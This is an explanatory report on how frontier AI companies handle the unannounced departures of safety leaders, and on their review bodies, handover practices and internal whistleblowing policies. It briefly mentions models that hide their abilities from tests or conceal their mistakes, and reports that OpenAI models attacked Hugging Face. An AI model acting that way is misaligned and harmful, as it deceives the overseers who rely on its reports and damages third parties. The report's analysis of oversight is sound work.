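# Safety review and whistleblowing at frontier AI companies when leaders leave without explanation

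## Safety leaders, quiet departures and the checks around them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety leaders are senior people with authority over testing, safeguards, alignment research (the effort to make models do what their developers intend) or the decision whether a model is safe to train or release. Sometimes a safety leader leaves and neither the person nor the company gives a public reason that anyone can check. The departure may or may not be significant, but someone has to take over the work, and people outside the company have to decide how to interpret it.

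### OpenAI's head of preparedness, 2025

On 14 April 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela announced on LinkedIn that he was now an intern. He had led OpenAI's Preparedness team since July 2024, testing the company's models for catastrophic risks such as helping someone make a biological weapon. He wrote that he had returned to hands-on work three weeks earlier (about 24 March), on a team that applies AI to healthcare, a change OpenAI had not announced.

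The newsletter Obsolete broke the news a day after the post, in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI released a new version of its safety policy the same day, 15 April (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A company spokesperson told the newsletter that Candela had worked closely on the new policy, would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity", and was for now "focusing on different areas within the company that he's really excited about". The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had recently restructured its safety organisation. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that Sandhini Agarwal had led for two months, now handled governance, and several teams shared the preparedness work.

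The company did not explain why it had kept quiet for three weeks or what had happened to any concerns Candela left unresolved. It also did not name a new head of preparedness. The remark about restructuring suggests that there wasn't one, though the spokesperson did not say so directly.

How much this mattered depends on what the job controlled. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the policy in force during his tenure, required the Preparedness team to design and run the tests, keep a scorecard rating each model from "low" to "critical" in four areas of danger, and send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. If a severe risk developed quickly, the team could ask for a fast-track review. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored "high" with safeguards in place, and to stop developing one that still scored "critical".

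People outside the team made the decisions, however. The Safety Advisory Group assessed each case and passed it up with a recommendation, the chief executive (or someone he designated) decided, and the board could reverse him. He could also decide without the advisory group. The document never mentions the head of the Preparedness team and assigns the team's duties to it as a whole. Candela therefore mostly controlled the evidence, including which tests to run, how to interpret them and when to raise an alarm. That still gave him considerable influence. Natalie Cone, who runs OpenAI's public forum, later described the team's work as "on the critical path" to releasing products.

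In an update on its voluntary commitments on 7 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still listed the preparedness team first among its safety teams. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published less than ten weeks later, no longer mentions the team or a monthly report. The old version gave the team the right to request a fast track, but the new wording is "we can request". This may be only a drafting change, but readers can no longer find out from the policy whose job it is to raise the alarm.

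Candela gave his account in July, in OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), a recorded conversation with Cone. He said he had felt himself drifting away from technical work since becoming a manager in 2009. At the end of 2024, as he was "wrapping up" his time on preparedness, the chief executive, Sam Altman, offered him a bigger role, but he asked to be an intern instead. He spent three months with the health team and then became head of recruiting. His account is believable, since someone who had broken with OpenAI over safety would be an odd choice to run its hiring. But he gave it at a recruiting event that OpenAI hosted, and nobody there asked him how he had handed over the safety work or to whom.

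OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness that December. Altman announced the appointment of Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, on 3 February 2026, according to *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026). The appointment came more than ten months after Candela's move, which the company had not announced publicly.

### What a framework settles and what it leaves to a person

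A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so the rule in 2025 was to halt development.

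Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising these rules in the summer of 2026, after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The rules are also no longer purely voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

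Before a company trains a model, a safety leader's work is largely forecasting and design. Someone has to describe how a capability could lead to severe harm (a threat model), build tests for that capability, and estimate when models will have it. The estimate matters because safeguards such as hardened security take time to put in place. During training, staff test intermediate versions of the model. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to repeat its tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled.

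Before release, under the 2025 framework, the sequence runs as follows:

1. Staff run a set of automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper study, for example by outside experts who try to draw the capability out.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections, how well they work and what risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing, or different conditions.
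4. The chief executive or a delegate decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Nearly all of this is written down, and a competent successor could continue from the documents. The job that OpenAI advertised in 2025 looks much the same. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it involves threat models, capability evaluations, risk thresholds, and determining when a model needs further safeguards or restrictions.

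Judgement is harder to hand over. Under the framework, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold depends partly on "holistic judgment". OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, so two careful people could look at the same scores, somewhat below the threshold, and disagree about whether they are low enough to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

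A safety leader may also have informal authority that no framework confers and that a successor does not inherit with the title. OpenAI moved Candela's predecessor, MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024, also without an announcement. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

A departing leader also takes away knowledge of unresolved problems, such as a test that nobody quite trusts or a safeguard that was promised for the last release and not yet built. Another former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were so siloed that he or she could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. Both witnesses are anonymous and spoke to the same outlet, so neither remark proves much about OpenAI in particular. But if the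 second is even roughly right, the few people who did know these things were more important than their job descriptions suggested.

Spreading safety work over several teams under a committee may well reduce a company's dependence on one person's memory and standing, which is already a problem before that person leaves. OpenAI's spokesperson similarly defended the one-year terms on the Safety Advisory Group as a way to balance continuity and fresh perspectives. Whether this approach works depends on how the company hands over the role.

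An internal channel is a route for reporting a concern inside the company, such as a hotline, a compliance office or a board member. Under the 2025 framework, any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI undertakes to track and investigate it. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results. Whistleblowing is the broader term for an insider's report of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. Colleagues will often mention a worry to the head of safety long before anyone files a report, and the head of safety may also have something to report. When the head of safety leaves, staff can still use the hotline, but they lose a colleague with whom they could raise concerns informally.

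### Kinds of exit and kinds of silence

People leave a safety role in at least five ways.

- Resignation: the person decides to go. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned in October 2024 and published his reasons, among them limits on what he could publish.
- A move to another role: the person stays with the company but gives up the authority over safety, as Mądry and Candela did.
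- Removal through reorganisation: the company abolishes or merges a unit and the post goes with it. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of "chief futurist", as The Next Web reported.
- Dismissal: the company ends the employment. Fortune (2024) described Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the safety staff who left OpenAI that spring, as reportedly fired for leaking information.
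- Agreed separation: the two sides negotiate the exit and its terms, which may include a payment and an agreed form of words. An outsider can seldom tell it from a resignation.

Knowing whether a leader resigned, was dismissed or left by agreement is useful because it shows who made the decision and so who could explain it. The leader could explain a resignation, and the company could explain a dismissal. After an agreed separation, perhaps neither is free to answer.

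Departures do not always fit a single category. Candela said he asked to move, but according to the spokesperson's dates, Agarwal had taken over the Safety Advisory Group about five weeks earlier, and OpenAI was dividing up the preparedness work at around the same time. The public record does not show whether Candela wanted to leave and the company took the opportunity to reorganise, or whether the reorganisation came first and left him less of a job to stay for.

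A departure that is unexplained at first may be explained within days. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, posted "I resigned" on 14 May 2024 and gave no reason. By 17 May he had written that safety had come second to "shiny products", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Fortune also reported that OpenAI never gave his team the computing power it had promised, a claim that outsiders may be able to check. Other leaders explain themselves as they leave. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in the autumn of 2026 and made his case in an essay in *The Atlantic*, as *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

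A vague explanation is a separate case because it gives no real reason and makes no claim that any fact could disprove. For example, "different areas within the company that he's really excited about" would be equally true whether he had begged for the move or the company had pushed him into it.

By these definitions, Candela's departure was silent from late March until 14 April, when he gave a personal reason in a LinkedIn post. The July conversation added detail. He did the internship and stayed at OpenAI, which can be checked, but his wish to write code again cannot. The company's own explanation remained vague.

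### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When a safety leader leaves, coverage tends to treat three questions as one: why the person left, whether there is a safety problem, and whether the checks still work without that person. Answering one of these does not answer the other two.

The first report on Candela, published by Obsolete, is an example. It presented his move alongside two other stories from the same two weeks. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, and on 14 April, the day of the LinkedIn post, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI said the first story was not "very fair" and responded to complaints about the second by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both stories are relevant to whether there was a safety problem, and both would have been just as troubling if Candela had stayed in his post.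 But they are almost worthless as evidence of why he left, because nothing in the report connects them to his decision.

Even if Candela's July account is true in every detail, his feelings about management don't show whether the checks were working. For the three weeks between his move and the new framework, OpenAI's published policy assigned the scorecard, the monthly report and the fast-track request to a team he no longer led, while the company was restructuring the work. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in that interval. The checks may have run well under other people, but outsiders had no way to tell.

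Conversely, a safety leader may resign in protest over budgets or strategy while every test runs on time and the board reads every report.

When three people with safety or ethics roles left OpenAI within weeks of each other in 2026, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* cautioned that it would be unfair to assume a shared disagreement without evidence, and asked instead who inside the company could still push back on a release. That question is more useful than speculating about motive, though the facts needed to answer it may be disputed. For example, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, but that OpenAI maintains the team still exists.

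In September 2026, alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he asked the rest of the world to judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can rarely verify a leader's private motive for leaving, but they can check a successor's appointment or a completed test report if the company publishes it.

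## Who reviews safety decisions, and how a safety role is handed over

The head of safety at a frontier AI company usually advises on decisions that someone else makes. To hand over the role properly, the company has to find a successor and know which powers come with the post and which review body supports it. A review body is a committee, board or trust that can examine management's safety decisions and, in some cases, reverse them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published information about theirs.

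### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework on 1 September 2026, when it designated a model as Critical for the first time. That version is therefore the one to consult on who decided what that summer.

Under that version, the Safety Advisory Group reads the reports on each model and makes recommendations to the chief executive, but it cannot block a release. Its members come from several parts of the company and advise the management that employs them. When it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model, OpenAI lets the group decide. But OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, a sensible engineering goal that is slightly odd to set for a group meant to oversee safety.

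In February 2025, OpenAI said its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release over unresolved safety concerns. That October, the company restructured itself as a for-profit public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, under conditions set by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

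The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI goes further by requiring a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Because the company has to ask for approval, the committee does not first have to discover that something is wrong, as it would if it could only halt releases. The memorandum describes the approval right as existing practice. However, OpenAI only has to give the contract to the Attorney General, not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell which actions need approval or how far in advance.

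The memorandum requires the committee's chair, but no other member, to sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. This condition applies to the first chair under the agreement, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, and would apply to any successor. Former OpenAI employee Page Hedley noted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the two boards were identical apart from Kolter at the time of the restructuring. Both attorneys general required a second nonprofit-only director within a year. Company directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they make safety decisions. This is hard to enforce because directors seldom record an improper reason for a decision.

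The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives everything the board receives, including anything on safety. But if management never tells the board about a problem, the chair will not learn of it this way. A head of safety is one of the few people who would notice the omission, so the committee has good reason to care who holds that post.

OpenAI has published no rule on what happens when that person leaves. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on legal compliance, assigns responsibility for California's law to one legal entity and for the European Union's code of practice to another, not to any officer. OpenAI must warn California before it materially changes the committee's authority, and Delaware before it significantly changes its corporate governance. Changing who supplies the committee with evidence probably requires neither warning.

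### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than any safety leader has under OpenAI's frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, requires the company to maintain this position. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, monitors whether safety work has enough resources, and interprets the policy where it is unclear.

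Anthropic makes its main safety decisions through a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report assesses the dangers of the company's models and whether their benefits justify them. In-house experts draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release or development plans that depend on it. On a natural reading of the policy, both have to agree, which gives the officer a veto. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them, and a determined chief executive might read it differently.

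The officer is a member of staff. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, had taken over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. A co-founder probably has enough standing to refuse a chief executive, but he also has a large stake in the company's success.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust sit above these executives. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's 2023 account, they choose a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's terms without its consent.

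Both bodies receive the Risk Report, the executives' decision and the internal criticism, but only after the executives have approved the report. In the ordinary case, then, the policy does not give either of them a say before the decision. (The board can still overrule or replace a chief executive under ordinary company law.)

The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same threat. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the decision. Requiring further approval makes sense here, because a company in a race can always make this argument. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role, and in practice it may well be the two executives who want to go ahead.

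The Trust gained further powers in April 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), it can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. The company must also brief it regularly. External reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the decision.

Anthropic promises to "maintain the position" of the officer, so abolishing it would require a change of policy, which the board must approve in consultation with the Trust. The policy does not specify who appoints or removes the officer, how long the post may stay empty after an officer leaves, or whether the chief executive may decide alone in the meantime. Anthropic must also share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, which helps with continuity because the officer cannot be the only person who knows what is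 in it.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Alphabet, relies on internal councils to review safety decisions. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The company may release the model only after an appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate, so on paper that body can stop a release.

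The framework is less clear about which body this is. The February 2025 version gave three examples: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. In 2025 the laboratory's co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, and its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Both are executives, and the framework does not require any council to have an outside member. It also gives Alphabet's board no part in release decisions. The councils see the safety case, but the framework does not list what else they must be told.

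Google DeepMind has published no rule for the departure of a safety leader, and it may have no post to which such a rule would apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in any detail. Three others (G42, Cohere and Microsoft) mentioned something similar, and the median score on this point was zero.

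### Three lines of defence

Banks and insurers commonly divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The first is the people who do the work and manage its daily risks. The second is risk specialists who set limits and question and monitor the work. The third is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else is doing what they claim and reports to the board rather than to management. The arrangement reflects a trade-off, because the engineers building a model know the most about it but also have the most to lose from a delay, while auditors have little to lose but rely on others for almost everything they know about the model.

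At OpenAI, some teams train models and build safeguards, while the head of safety systems and the Safety Advisory Group oversee risk. The company's published frameworks don't mention internal audit, only legal and compliance reviews, which are another form of oversight by management. The California memorandum requires the company to have an audit and risk committee made up entirely of independent directors, so any internal auditors would have a committee to report to.

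Anthropic comes closer. It reviews its own implementation of the policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside firm to check whether it followed the main procedures. This covers only part of an auditor's job, because the firm can check whether the right people approved a Risk Report but not whether the report is right. The Responsible Scaling Officer also both approves deployments and oversees whether the company follows the policy in approving them.

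Jonas Schuett, who studies risk governance at AI companies, argued for a separate audit function in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He wrote that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, that the risks are hard to assess, and that developers did not seem to follow established practice in governing them. Internal auditors could find safety procedures that aren't working, report risks to directors without going through the executives who want to launch, and hear concerns from employees.

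The departure of a safety leader is another argument for an audit function. Auditors who had already checked which safeguards the company promised and which it built would have their own record, so the successor would not have to reconstruct one from the departing leader's memory.

Schuett also noted that internal audit slows a company down, that senior management can capture it, and that it is only as good as the auditors' ability to recognise a bad practice. The last limit is probably the most serious for AI, because few settled standards exist for testing AI models, whereas a financial auditor can compare a company's books with settled accounting standards. An auditor can establish that a test took place on the promised date and that someone recorded the result, but whether the test would catch a model that was hiding its abilities is still a research question.

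The evidence for internal audit is also indirect. Schuett argues from audit's record in other industries, which is mixed, since banks with all three lines of defense still failed in 2008. An audit department could detect that a safety team had stopped working, but it should not be expected to catch problems that a good safety team missed.

Very few companies have adopted this practice. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks a score of zero for involving internal audit. The median score for governance as a whole was 20%, but a company that copied each peer's best practice would have scored 75%, a wider gap than for any other part of the frameworks. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be invented. Their scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less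 than it has written down.

### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. His work included aligning models and testing them for dangerous capabilities. In the second week of July 2026 he told staff that he was leaving, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relayed a report in *Wired*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

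Neither PYMNTS nor Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, gives Heidecke's own reason for leaving. The order of events is also uncertain. PYMNTS puts the reorganisation before his departure, while Stan's article puts it after his departure in one place and before it in another. If he left because his job was shrinking, the case would resemble one reading of Candela's move the year before, but nobody has published enough to tell whether he did.

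In his memo, Chen justified the merger by saying that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever before. He added in a statement to *Wired* that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is reasonable, because a safety team can change a model during training but can do little except object if it first sees the model shortly before launch.

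The argument against the merger is that one executive is now responsible for both research progress and safety. When the two conflict, she may settle the dispute herself without the chief executive or the board learning of it. In banking terms, the merger puts the people who oversee risk in the same unit as the people who create it. Chen's own reasons also support this argument, since shorter release cycles leave less time to object and make each objection more disruptive.

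It is less clear how much independence the safety teams lost. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead, so they may not have had much to lose. OpenAI's frameworks had not given Heidecke a veto, so his departure did not remove one, at least on paper. The *Frontier Governance Framework* allowed the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness to propose changes to it.

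By the end of July, Dylan Scandinaro, who had been head of preparedness for about five months, had also changed jobs. He moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI disputes that it disbanded his old team, but not that senior staff in existing teams now have separate responsibility for biological and cyber risks. A spokesperson said that the leaders for these areas and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The spokesperson left out the word "interim", but it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI had made her appointment permanent or the spokesperson had just shortened her title.

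The Next Web gives arguments on both sides of this arrangement. Warnings sent to a central risk team can end up filed away, far from the engineers who could act on them. But a central team sees how risks in different areas combine, and regulators, reporters and its own colleagues can hold it to account afterwards. When OpenAI slowed work on its next model in August, it did not say who made the decision.

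Safety staff can be involved early and reviews can still be independent, provided that different people do each job. The merged organisation can build safety into models while the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee remain outside it. For that to work, the advisory group needs members who do not answer to Glaese, and the head of safety systems needs a way to reach the board's committee without going through her. OpenAI's published frameworks guarantee neither. Glaese publicly defended holding up training runs for as long as it took to meet new safety requirements, as Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported, so an executive with both jobs can still slow research down. But this followed a serious breach, and the structure faces a harder test when a researcher has a doubt shortly before a launch and no such breach has occurred.

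### A handover procedure

Finance already has handover rules. Since 2016, Britain's regime for senior managers has required banks to give each of them a written statement of responsibilities, and the regime later expanded to insurers and other financial firms. Section 25.9 of the Financial Conduct Authority's rules on systems and controls requires a firm to take all reasonable steps to ensure that a new senior manager starts with all the information and material they could reasonably expect to have. Under the regulator's guidance, this should cover possible rule breaches and regulators' unresolved concerns, and include judgement and opinion as well as facts. The regulator suggests a handover certificate from the predecessor as one method, but accepts that this will sometimes be impractical.

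The duty falls on the firm, which is sensible because the person leaving may be angry, ill or already working for a competitor. It also applies when an existing manager's responsibilities change, so a comparable rule would have covered Candela, who stayed at OpenAI but gave up his preparedness role.

None of this applies to decisions about the safety of AI models. A company could adopt something similar voluntarily, or a regulator could require it. The procedure below is based on finance and company law where possible, and the rest is inferred from the gaps described above.

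1. Management notifies the review body as soon as it knows that the safety leader will leave or change jobs, and before it makes any announcement. At OpenAI this would be the Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic the board and the Trust. For dismissals there is a stronger precedent in banking. Under the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, a bank cannot remove its head of risk without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role. Extending the idea to resignations and internal moves is an inference.

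2. The departing leader writes and signs a list of unresolved risks and dissents. It should include safeguards that the company promised and has not built, tests that the leader does not trust, and recommendations that management rejected, with the reasons. The part on unresolved risks follows the British handover rule. The part on dissents has a precedent in the UK Corporate Governance Code, under which a non-executive director who resigns with unresolved concerns should set them out in a written statement for the board. Having the successor countersign the list, and sending a copy to the review body, are inferences. Anthropic already reports noteworthy departures from its planned safeguards in each Risk Report, but a leader who left just after one appeared could leave a gap of nearly six months.

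3. The company names an interim holder with the same powers, including any veto, from the day the leader stops work. British rules have long allowed a temporary replacement to cover an unforeseen absence for up to twelve weeks without the regulator's prior approval, although the regulators proposed loosening this limit in 2025. So the idea of a time limit comes from finance, while the transfer of the veto is an inference. At Anthropic it would mean that an interim Responsible Scaling Officer could refuse to approve a Risk Report. OpenAI has no published veto to transfer, and would first have to write down what its head of safety systems could block in practice. An interim who hopes to get the job permanently is also in a weak position to refuse the person who will fill it, which is a reason to give the review body a say in the appointment.

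4. An independent director interviews the departing leader in private, with no executive or company lawyer in the room. The director should ask whether management ever changed or withheld evidence, which pending decision worries the leader most, and who else knows about it. OpenAI's obvious interviewer is the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who cannot sit on the company's board. No rule in finance requires this interview. The nearest practice is the private meeting that internal auditors hold with directors, and the banking directive also gives a head of risk direct access to the board. Applying either to an exit is an inference.

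5. The interim reviews every pending launch. For each model in late training or awaiting release, the interim checks which judgements rested on the departing leader's word, and either confirms them or reopens them. Any launch to which the leader objected goes to the review body before it proceeds. This step has no precedent in the rules above and is entirely an inference. It will also cost time, so a company might reasonably limit it to models near a danger threshold.

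A departing leader may write a bland list of unresolved risks in the second step, knowing that a plaintiff's lawyer would ask for the signed list after an accident. The interview in the fourth step partly remedies this, because a director can ask about whatever the list leaves out. Even a bland list is useful, because if a serious problem comes to light later, the review body can check whether the leader had listed it and, if so, what the successor did about it.

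When a leader leaves suddenly or refuses to cooperate, a deputy can compile the list from test reports and minutes, and the review body should know that the leader did not sign it. The interim leader then starts with less information. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's models attacked the software company Hugging Face some weeks before the end of July 2026, so OpenAI was changing its head of safety systems at about the same time as it faced one of its most serious incidents.

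## Reporting a concern inside the company

When a safety leader leaves, some colleagues may still be waiting for a reply to concerns they raised. Someone else has to take over each concern, find out what happened and reply. A whistleblowing policy should make this possible by setting out who can report what to whom and how the company will respond. OpenAI and Anthropic have published such policies. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has also set minimum standards for internal reporting channels at the largest developers.

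### A report at OpenAI

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, a three-page document (OpenAI, 2024). It replaced this with a thirteen-page version on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors, can file a report. OpenAI asks contractors to go to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI employees. The policy mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union.

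The reporter needs a reasonable belief, not proof. OpenAI's next steps depend on how it classifies the report. "Misconduct" covers breaches of law or company policy, including fraud and intentional violations of AI safety rules. An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm someone. OpenAI's examples include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or security investigators. They can also use the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that the company introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and determines whether anyone broke a rule. The investigator then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate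 manager". The reporter should get an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and hear when the case closes. After complaints about retaliation or harassment, OpenAI may check on the reporter again 30 to 45 days later.

For an AI Safety Concern, OpenAI prefers staff to start with ordinary discussion, because these issues usually need a lot of context. But staff can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then works with subject experts to check whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. It may let the decision stand, or escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation".

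The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies, listed the new deadlines among the policy's most important improvements in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). But the deadlines apply only to reports of misconduct. OpenAI promises to notify anyone who files an AI Safety Concern once the review ends, without setting a deadline.

An employee who knows that an evaluation was skipped would do well to report it as a possible breach of policy or law as well as a safety concern. Otherwise the review could conclude, perhaps correctly, that a manager with the authority to skip the evaluation decided to do so, and the model would remain untested.

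The policy gives employees no right to appeal the outcome of a report. OpenAI warns that it may not resolve every safety concern to the employee's complete satisfaction, which is reasonable, since safety staff often disagree in good faith. AIWI objects that employees also have no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. They can raise the concern with another manager or file another report, but Compliance decides whether it reaches the committee.

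OpenAI's 2024 policy sent reports to the company's legal team, which would also have to defend it against the person reporting. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out this conflict of interest. Compliance now coordinates the process. AIWI considered this an improvement but could not tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. OpenAI has also not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege, which could keep its lawyers' discussions of a report out of a later court case.

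For safety concerns, the choice of experts may matter more than the role of the lawyers. Few people understand a particular evaluation well, and those who do may have helped decide to skip it. After OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation, its safety teams reported to the executive responsible for research. The company's misconduct procedure includes a check for conflicts of interest, but its procedure for safety concerns doesn't mention one.

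Since September 2026, OpenAI's staff have had a separate route for reporting how a model behaves, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, such as a model that concealed its mistakes. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no deadline. The route is useful, but it covers how models behave and would not help an employee whose manager skipped a test.

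An employee might prefer to confide in an outside evaluator, an independent organisation with access to the company's models, staff or records. OpenAI announced a pilot programme for embedded evaluators in November 2026. The evaluators must involve OpenAI if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Most staff therefore cannot use the evaluators to bypass management confidentially.

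### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's "RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy", published in December 2025, explains how people who work for the company can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). AIWI called the whistleblowing policy partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The whistleblowing policy might not cover a danger that the RSP does not address.

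Anthropic's internal rules seem to be broader. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI and grades companies on safety, sent AI companies a multiple-choice questionnaire about their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic answered that its policy covered pressure to suppress concerns, misleading statements to regulators or the public, and credible safety concerns even when nobody had broken a rule. OpenAI selected all of these except misleading statements.

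The two companies also differ on who can report. Anthropic told the institute that it protected former employees, research collaborators and suppliers, and that former employees faced no restrictions. OpenAI replied that some channels, such as a current HR representative, were inherently unavailable to people who had left. This difference matters when a departing safety leader has a concern.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic offered three main channels for safety concerns, with confidentiality protections. Anthropic appears to have left the institute's question about deadlines blank, which makes timing harder to compare. It claimed to have a documented procedure for investigating retaliation, including a right of appeal. This helps people punished for reporting, but does not let them appeal a finding that their original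 concern was unfounded.

Anthropic's main conflict of interest involves its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously notify this officer of possible noncompliance, and could report the officer's own conduct to the board. But the officer also approves deployments, so a report of a skipped evaluation may go to the person who agreed to skip it. A company could avoid this by sending a copy of every such report to a director.

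### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

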